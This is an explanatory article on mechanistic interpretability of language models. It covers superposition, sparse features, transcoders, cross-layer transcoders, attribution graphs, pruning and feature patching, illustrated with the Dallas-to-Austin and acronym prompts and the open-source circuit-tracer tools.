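# Circuit tracing and chain-of-thought tracing: linking what happens inside language models to human concepts

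## What do these methods try to link, and why are single neurons not enough?

Circuit tracing and chain-of-thought tracing are two families of methods for explaining why a large language model gave a particular answer. In circuit tracing, researchers examine the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, pick out internal states that seem to match concepts a person could name, and map how those states influence one another. In chain-of-thought tracing, researchers use the reasoning that many models write out before they answer (the "chain of thought") and try to follow the answer back through the written steps.

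These methods exist because developers cannot tell how a language model works simply by reading its weights. Training adjusts billions of these numerical weights until the model predicts text well, and nobody writes the model's rules by hand.

The comparison with a microscope comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025), which took neuroscience as its example and described an attempt to build "a kind of AI microscope". An older phrase, "microscope AI", referred instead to learning about the world by inspecting what a trained model has picked up from its data. Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) used it this way in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In the research behind the 2025 post, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) hoped to find the units that play the same part in a model as the cells that microscopes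 revealed in living things. They called the analogy loose, since biologists know what a cell is but nobody has a settled account of the corresponding unit in a language model.

### One prompt through a transformer

Lindsey and colleagues gave the prompt *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is* to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued with "Austin".

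Like nearly all language models, Claude is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers outside the big laboratories do much of this work on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers.

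Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, which is how something about "Dallas" can reach the position of "is", where the model must make its prediction. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms whatever information has arrived there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the existing one, so that, in the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the state after layer *i* is a running sum:

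r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output, m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the MLP output, and r⁽⁰⁾ is the original token vector. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a much later layer can use information that an early layer added, such as the fact that the text mentions a city in Texas.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token, and on this prompt "Austin" has the highest. A single computation from input tokens to logits is called a forward pass.

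### Why a single neuron makes a poor unit

An MLP expands the vector at each position into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the vector's original size. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, or about 459,000 in all.

Most neurons in a language model do not stand for a single concept such as Texas. Early interpretability research studied neurons in image models one at a time, and some of those neurons do respond to just one thing, such as a curve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) relates this approach to the "Neuron Doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the individual neuron is the basic unit of structure and function. Most neurons in language models are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things.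 *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *DUNE* (2026) describes one in Google's small Gemma 3 270M model that is active on chemical, biological and software-related passages. An observer who sees that a polysemantic neuron is active on the Dallas prompt therefore learns very little about what the model is representing.

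The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The columns of W are the directions that the network assigns to the features, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning each was usually off, it represented more than two, with some interference between them. A linear network, without the ReLU, never represented more than two.

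Sparsity matters because features that share dimensions can interfere when they are active together. Suppose five features are represented by evenly spaced directions in a plane, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the two far ones read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the active feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are active at strength 1, each reads 0.19 and is removed by the same step, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62 and remains. The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together. Concepts in text plausibly meet that condition, since any particular concept, such as Dallas, is absent from most sentences.

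Elhage and colleagues were cautious about applying their toy results to real networks. Polysemantic neurons also do not by themselves prove superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a model that has a single on-off neuron. Suppose four equally likely features, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it produces a neuron with two unrelated meanings without any superposition. This is why Bricken and colleagues failed when they tried to train neurons with one meaning each by forcing activity to be sparse.

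### Features and circuits

If a concept is a pattern across neurons, then the thing to look for is a direction in the space of activations. Interpretability researchers call such a unit a feature. Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector x of an MLP as a sum,

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

in which each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature *i* is active on this input, and b is a constant. The sum has more directions than the layer has neurons, but on any one input nearly all the fᵢ are zero. On the Dallas prompt one would hope to see a handful of active features with labels like "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital". In their own experiment, Bricken and colleagues broke a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, most of them easier to interpret than the neurons.

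The concept of a feature is not firmly defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any, and three years later Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfactory formal definition. It is also unclear whether models are built out of features or researchers impose features afterwards as a convenient description.

A circuit is a set of units, and the influences between them, that accounts for some behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder (a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers) and drew the features' influences on each other as a graph. On the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, "capital" features promote features for naming a capital, and the two paths meet in features that raise the score of "Austin".

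To check a proposed circuit, researchers commonly freeze everything outside it at an average value and measure how much of the behaviour is left. For a sentence beginning "The parents", the behaviour might be the gap between the logits of "are" and "is". Writing m for that gap, the measure is

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit is frozen. A score of 1 means that the circuit does the whole job. A companion measure, completeness, is the same fraction with the circuit frozen and everything else left running, and there the ideal is 0.

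### How much groups of neurons can explain

In 2026, Arora and colleagues complicated the case against neurons. They noticed that earlier comparisons had measured neurons too late, after the MLP had mixed them back into the residual stream. Measuring before that step made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. When they also estimated each neuron's influence with a better method, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, roughly matching circuits made of learned features.

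They also tested the Dallas question on a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method picked out 257 influential neurons, and they chose 23 of these by hand, using machine-written descriptions. The 23 fell into the same groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, such as Dallas, Texas and capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

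The individual neurons in those groups are still rather odd. One in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". We can understand their role only by looking at the group as a whole.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons without deciding beforehand what to look for. They ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and grouped neurons that repeatedly mattered together. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the damage from removing neurons by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ. Deleting the six gave a median of 4.99. Deleting nearly everything else in those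 layers and keeping the six, plus four neurons that are active almost everywhere, gave 0.053. Yet on prompts where the model relies on the group, removing any single member changed almost nothing because the others compensated, so testing the neurons one by one would have suggested that none of them mattered.

The main weakness is low coverage. Small groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most of the groups complete stock phrases or lower the probability of particular words. Only 3.7% do retrieval or computation, the category that would include the Dallas question. The search could have missed some groups, so the true coverage could be higher than 10.3%.

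How easily single neurons can be interpreted also depends on the model's architecture. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons are markedly less polysemantic in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built for readability, in which an 11-neuron circuit with a faithfulness of 0.95 predicts "eat" in a story about a hungry character. Neurons are therefore more useful for interpretation than was once thought, but relying on one at a time is still not enough.

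### Inside one pass, and across many

Everything described so far happens within a single forward pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, produced "Austin" without writing "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as doing such reasoning "in its head", in contrast to the "thinking out loud" of a chain of thought.

Suppose a user asks for reasoning first, and the model writes, "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin." This takes a dozen or so passes, one for each token, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. "Texas" can now exist both in the text and as an internal state. To produce "Austin", the model may use attention to draw on the written "Texas", go back to "Dallas" in the question and work out Texas again, or do both. The text is the same in every case. Sharkey and colleagues count reading a chain of thought as interpretability only in a loose sense,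 since it doesn't directly use the model's internals.

"Chain-of-thought traceability" has no standard definition. Here it means how far one can trace an answer to the model's written reasoning steps, and those steps to its internal computation. Researchers test the first link by editing the steps.

### From correlation to cause

The weakest evidence that an internal state represents Texas is a correlation, meaning that the state tends to be active on text about Texas. Researchers usually establish this by collecting the passages that activate the state most and looking for a common theme, but people find themes easily. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Even arbitrarily chosen directions can yield a believable theme. A state may also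 track Texas reliably without any later layer using it.

A prediction test is harder to pass by luck. The researcher fixes the label first, then uses it to predict activity on new text, ideally including difficult cases such as a passage about Houston that never mentions Texas, or one about Texas hold 'em. A label that fits only the original sample will fail this test. If the predictions are correct, we learn when the internal state is active, but not what it does.

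Researchers test these links by intervening on the model's features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This answer is persuasive because, although enough damage to any part of a model will change its output, random damage is unlikely to produce the capital of California. The team had also fixed its feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects.

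Interventions can also mislead, because they can push a model into states it would never reach on ordinary text, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Null results are also hard to interpret, as with the six "an" neurons. In the neuron version of the Dallas experiment, steering the group labelled "state" left the top answer unchanged, which could mean that the label was wrong or that other neurons compensated for the change.

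An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, but it is faithful only if it describes what actually produced the answer. For the Dallas prompt, it is plausible that the model worked out the state and then its capital. It is about as plausible that the model memorised the link because Dallas, "capital" and Austin often appeared together in training. The California swap favours the first account. But Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of a shortcut running alongside the two-step route, so the two-step account is faithful but incomplete.

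A model that writes "Dallas is in Texas, so the answer is Austin" describes the same two steps in prose, and would write it just as fluently if it had used only the shortcut. Sharkey and colleagues point to several interpretations of model internals that looked convincing and later turned out to be false. Written reasoning is probably more likely to mislead in this way than a diagram of features, because fluent text sounds right whether or not it matches what the model computed.

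## How does circuit tracing turn one prediction into a graph of concepts?

*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), explains the method Lindsey and colleagues used to graph the Dallas prompt. The researchers train a network of sparse features to stand in for the model's MLP layers. For one prompt and one predicted token, they compute how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the prediction. They then discard the features that matter least, group the rest by hand, and test the result by changing features in the original model.

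### Transcoders

The stand-in network is a kind of transcoder, a tool that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because earlier features were hard to connect to one another. Bricken and colleagues had found their features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds a set of activations from a few active features. An SAE shows what the model represents at one point, but not how the next MLP uses it. Tracing one SAE feature's effect through an MLP usually means following many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function.

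A researcher can still measure the effect on a single prompt, but the result may not hold on other prompts. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt. As Dunefsky and colleagues point out, we wouldn't know from this whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature fails to activate it on some prompts.

A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input x and computes

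z = ReLU(Ex + b)

TC(x) = Dz + b′

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The matching row of E is the feature's encoder vector, and its dot product with x (plus an offset from b) determines how active the feature is. The matching column of D is the feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The list z is much longer than x, often 32 times as long or more according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) in *circuit-tracer*. Training minimises

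‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The left-hand term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP's. The other term penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

Once transcoders replace the MLPs, the effect of feature *i* on a later feature *j* at the same token has a simple form:

contribution = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

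Here dᵢ is the earlier feature's decoder vector and eⱼ is the later feature's encoder vector. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The dot product stays fixed after training, so researchers can study it without running any text. Dunefsky and colleagues similarly studied a feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, by multiplying its encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are surname endings, mostly Polish.

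### Features that write to every later layer

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept tends to be repeated across layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying old information for later layers to use it. When Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders on the prompt *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*, the graph contained a path of length seven with only Copenhagen features.

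Their solution is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every layer after it. Write xₗ for the residual stream at layer *l* and yₗ for the real MLP output there. The features at layer *l* have activations

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

where Eₗ is the encoder matrix for that layer. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output adds up contributions from all the features so far:

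ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

The matrix Dₖₗ holds the decoder vectors that features at layer *k* use to write to layer *l*. A Copenhagen feature at layer 1 can therefore supply "Copenhagen" to every later layer by itself, so features at layer 1 replace the chain of seven. For one analogy prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared error, added up over layers:

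L_reconstruction = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

The sparsity penalty is

L_sparsity = λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dₗ,ᵢ‖ · aₗ,ᵢ)

where aₗ,ᵢ is the activation of feature *i* at layer *l*, ‖Dₗ,ᵢ‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If c and the decoder length are both 1, an activation of 0.1 costs about 0.10, an activation of 3 costs 0.995, and an activation of 30 costs almost exactly 1. The penalty therefore comes close to counting the active features, whereas the penalty of Dunefsky and colleagues charges ten times as much for an activation of 30 as for one of 3. Including the decoder length closes a loophole, since a feature could otherwise escape the penalty by shrinking its activation and lengthening its decoder vectors to match.

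Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. The largest CLT had 30 million features for Haiku and 10 million for the small model. Haiku's CLT averaged about 235 active features per token, with a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the small model's averaged about 88, with an error of 11.5%.

In a model with *n* layers, a CLT has about *n*/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. But Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs do at least as well for a given amount of training compute, because they need fewer features. Researchers from five organisations compared the designs on GPT-2 in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath (2025). CLTs generally performed better at equal parameter counts, but per-layer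 transcoders weren't dramatically worse, and many outside researchers use them because they are easier to train.

### A stand-in that matches the model on one prompt

Replacing every MLP's output with its CLT reconstruction produces the replacement model. Attention runs as usual, and the model can process any text. But errors build up across layers, because each layer's features take their input from a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have distorted. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's only about half the time.

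To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact version, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record what happens. At each layer and token position they subtract the CLT's estimate from the true MLP output,

error = yₗ − ŷₗ

and add this difference back in as a constant. Each of these constants later becomes an error node in the graph. It stands for activity that the features failed to reproduce, and it has no interpretation of its own.

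They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values. The attention patterns are the weights that determine how much each position draws from every earlier one. The normalisation denominators are measures of the residual vector's size, and the transformer divides the vector by them before passing it to attention or an MLP.

On this prompt, the local replacement model now reproduces every activation and logit of the original. Its construction guarantees this match, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point.

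### Why freezing makes the effects add up

Without freezing, the effect of one feature would depend on how active all the others were, so the "Texas" feature's contribution to "Austin" would have no single value.

Take attention. The vector that an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) adds at position *t* is a weighted sum over positions *s*,

Σₛ αₜₛ V xₛ

where V is a fixed matrix and αₜₛ is the attention weight. In the original model the weights αₜₛ themselves depend on the residual stream, through a nonlinear function. Once they are constants, doubling xₛ doubles its contribution, and the contributions of different features simply add. Normalisation works the same way, since dividing by a fixed number is only a change of scale. And the MLPs no longer stand between features, because CLT features write their results straight into the residual stream.

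The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each feature. Circuit tracing therefore explains the preactivation, the number that goes into the threshold, rather than the activation that comes out. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, gives two reasons for this choice. The preactivation splits exactly into a sum of contributions, and even when the feature is off, it shows what kept the feature below its threshold.

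### Nodes and edges

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. Each feature node belongs to one token position, so the same feature can appear several times. Edges start at tokens, features or errors, and end at features or logits.

The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

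A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the strength of the connection between the two in the local replacement model. In full,

w(s→t) = Σₗ dₛ,ₗᵀ Jₗ eₜ

The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. The vector dₛ,ₗ is what the source writes at layer *l*, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix Jₗ adds up every frozen route from the source's write at layer *l* to the target. A route can run straight up the residual stream or pass through one or more attention heads, each of which multiplies the signal by its frozen attention weight and its matrix V. With per-layer transcoders, the source writes at only one layer, so the sum has one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler form on a Gemma model that takes both images and text.

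Because everything between features is now linear, the preactivation hₜ of a target is the sum of its incoming edges:

hₜ = Σₛ A(s→t)

The error nodes make this sum exact. An appendix to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* derives a similar sum but assumes that the transcoders make no errors. The later method shows the missing part as a node in the graph, so a reader can see how much of a feature's input remains unexplained.

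One backward pass (the calculation that normally produces gradients in training) gives all the edges into one target. The full graph needs a pass for every active feature, so longer prompts take more computation. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the logits and work backwards through the features with the most influence so far, leaving the rest unexplored.

An attribution graph covers one prompt. The joint post describes such graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds two numbers in general. The part of the virtual weights that runs straight up the residual stream is the same on every prompt, so it could help show these general methods, but many of the connections it contains are meaningless. Millions of features share that stream, so nearly all of them have some connection, including pairs that are never active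 together. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of even the largest weights linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together removes many of these meaningless links, but it also hides real ones in which one feature keeps another switched off.

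### Pruning

About a hundred features are active per token position on a typical prompt, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To shrink the graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their indirect influence on the output, which counts every path from a node to the logits.

They first replace each edge weight by its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. An edge of 0.6 then means that the source supplies 60% of the target's total input, counting pushes up and down alike. Call the resulting table of shares N. Multiplying N by itself gives the strengths of all two-step paths, multiplying again gives three-step paths, and so on. The total is

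B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A node's score is its entry in B for each logit, weighted by the probability of that token. The algorithm sorts the nodes by score and keeps those at the top until they account for 80% of the total. It then does the same for edges, with a cut-off of 98%.

This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and about 0.2% of the edges, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues call their cut-offs arbitrary and chose them by hand to get graphs that a person can read. The following figures are for the prompt *The International Advanced Security Group (IA*, which the model completes with "SG".

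| Node cut-off | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness here is the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from identified sources, counting pruned nodes as errors. This measure differs from the completeness of a neuron circuit.

Pruning can also make up for a transcoder that isn't very sparse. In the GPT-2 experiments in Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's post, the best results came from using transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the researchers wanted in the final graph, then pruning the graph to the desired size. Relying on sparsity or pruning alone explained less at the same graph size.

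### Supernodes

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. Researchers label each feature, mostly by reading the passages that activate it, and then group features that have the same role in the prompt being studied into a supernode. One prompt in *Circuit Tracing* contains the word "Digital", which activates three features that respond to the word in different cases and contexts. The prompt calls for an acronym, so only the word's initial D matters, and all three features connect to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into one supernode.

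The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average over the target supernode's members. Members that get most of their input from outside that supernode get more weight, since the others mainly pass on signals from within it.

Grouping features requires judgement. A feature that belongs in a "starts with D" group here might belong in an "electronics" group on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the step by clustering features, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. Researchers make the simple diagrams in papers by grouping features manually, and they leave out parts of the graph they found necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem".

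### Changing a feature in the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers need to test whether it also holds for the original model. They choose a feature, multiply its activation by a number M, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Setting M to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses it.

It isn't obvious how to do this with cross-layer features. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. The simplest approach, running the model and changing the residual stream at both layers, could count the same effect twice. In the original model, the activity at layer 3 may partly result from the activity at layer 2, so the change at layer 2 would already alter layer 3 before the researcher changes it directly. Over many layers, this could greatly exaggerate the feature's effect.

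Ameisen and colleagues avoid it with constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers. In each one, adjust the recorded MLP output by (M − 1) × a × dₗ, the difference that the multiplier makes to what the feature writes there.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in that range at these adjusted values, so that no change at one layer can affect the next.
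4. Run the model onwards from the end of the range, with attention patterns still frozen, and compare the later features and the logits with the originals.

A range that is too short misses some of what the feature writes, while one that is too long fixes the outputs of later features, so the researcher can't see how they respond. An alternative called iterative patching recalculates the features at every layer within the range. This captures the knock-on effects, but it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

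Constrained patching almost guarantees that a direct edge will pass its test, because the patch and the edge weight come from the same vectors. The informative results are the effects two or more steps away.

### A small graph with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the Dallas prompt activates a "Texas" feature at the position of "Dallas" and a "capital" feature at the position of "capital". Both feed a "say Austin" feature at the final position, which raises the logit of "Austin". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the residual stream has only two dimensions and that a single attention head copies vectors to the final position, scaling them only by its attention weight.

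The encoder vector of "say Austin" is (1, 2). "Texas" has an activation of 2 and writes the vector (0.4, 1.0), and the final position attends to "Dallas" with a weight of 0.5. So

w = 0.5 × (0.4 × 1 + 1.0 × 2) = 1.2

A = 2 × 1.2 = 2.4

"Capital" has an activation of 3 and writes (0.6, 0.5), with an attention weight of 0.25:

w = 0.25 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.4

A = 3 × 0.4 = 1.2

"Capital" is the more active feature, but its edge is half as strong. A weak "place name" feature, an error node and two edges into the logit complete the graph.

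| Edge | Source activation | Virtual weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" → "say Austin" | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| "capital" → "say Austin" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "place name" → "say Austin" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| error → "say Austin" | – | – | 0.3 |
| "say Austin" → "Austin" logit | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Texas" → "Austin" logit | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The edges into "say Austin" sum to 2.4 + 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 4.0. If its threshold is 1, the feature is on, with an activation of 4. The edges into the logit sum to 2.5.

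Pruning starts by converting each edge to a share of the total input to its target. "Say Austin" supplies 2.0 of the logit's 2.5, or 0.8, and "Texas" supplies the other 0.2 directly. "Texas" also supplies 2.4 of the 4.0 that goes into "say Austin", or 0.6, so its total influence on the logit is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.24 for "capital", 0.06 for the error node and 0.02 for "place name". With the 0.8 for "say Austin", the scores add up to 1.8. An 80% cut-off would remove almost all of such a small graph, so this example uses 99%. The top four nodes account for 98.9% of the total, and "place name" is removed because including it would exceed the cut-off.

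Suppose a researcher sets "Texas" to zero, using a patch that ends before the layer where "say Austin" gets its input. The graph predicts that "say Austin" will receive 4.0 − 2.4 = 1.6. This is still above the threshold, so the feature stays on and adds 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 to the logit. The direct edge from "Texas" adds nothing, so the logit falls from 2.5 to 0.8. "Capital" should not change, since no edge leads to it from "Texas".

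With a multiplier of −1, the input to "say Austin" would be 4.0 − 4.8 = −0.8, which switches the feature off. The logit would fall by 3.0 to −0.5. Doubling the earlier drop of 1.7 would give 3.4, so the threshold makes a difference even two steps from the change. Both predictions also assume that the error stays at 0.3, but in the original model, whatever the error node stands for may also change in response to the patch.

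### The acronym example

Ameisen and colleagues explain their method with the prompt *The National Digital Analytics Group (N*, which the 18-layer model completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym.

The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the correct place, so "Digital" promotes "say D_" and "Analytics" promotes "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. Some features combine letters, such as "say DA_", and the paths meet in features for "say DAG". Each word's group of features also has a direct edge to the logit through attention alone. Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the acronym starts with N.

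"National" has almost no influence in the graph, even though the model must somehow take into account that its N is already there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph cannot show because its attention is frozen.

They then tested the diagram by multiplying the features in one supernode at a time by −1. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial letter. "Say DA_" weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as it should if it depends on both. But suppressing "say _A" had little effect on the output. That supernode contains one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and affects the output mainly through "say DA_". The output responded only when they changed the multiplier to −5.

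For each supernode, the researchers also tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect on the output. The tests are therefore better evidence for the direction of the edges than for their size.

The same graph illustrates the problem of choosing a range. "Analytics" works mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are all at layer 13 or later. The effect of suppressing "Analytics" should level off as the patch approaches layer 13, then shrink beyond it because the patch begins to fix the outputs of the features that pass the effect on.

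### Running it oneself

In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for applying the method to models with public weights. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Decode Research built the method into Neuronpedia, its website for exploring model features.

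Neuronpedia requires no code. A user enters a prompt, gets a graph, groups its nodes into supernodes and can then suppress or amplify them. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, tried this on the Dallas prompt. Suppressing the "Texas" supernode changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York, and suppressing "capital" changed it to Texas. At that time, the site limited prompts to 64 tokens for Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, and most chains of thought are longer than that.

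The library gives users more control. It finds the active features, computes the edges, prunes the graph, opens it in a browser and runs interventions. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor (GPU) with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. Google's Colab service provides such a GPU for free. Larger models need up to 40 GB.

They repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times the activation they had on a matching prompt about Oakland, in layers 16 to 21. Before the change, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. Afterwards, "Sacramento" was the most likely output at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%.

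Large circuit-tracing projects need a lot of storage because transcoders are often much larger than the model they imitate. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which traced circuits in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, recommends 3 TB of disk space. Its experiments take about a day on a single high-end GPU with 140 GB of memory.

A few settings affect what a user sees. The defaults listed on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page include the same pruning cut-offs as the original paper and a limit of 7,500 feature nodes. The library also uses iterative patching unless the user chooses constrained patching, so its results may not be directly comparable with those in *Circuit Tracing*. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, a bug inflated the error nodes for one type of transcoder until January 2026, so some older graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 call for caution.

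Users can now also trace back from the difference between two logits, which helps with questions such as why a model chose "are" over "is". In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The graphs come from a research group called OpenMOSS and have extra nodes that show which pairs of features made the model attend from one position to another.

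Circuit tracing mainly requires a set of transcoders for the model being studied. Ready-made sets exist for several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and the largest is for a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. For any other model, users have to train their own. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU would take about 210 hours for Gemma-2 2B and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

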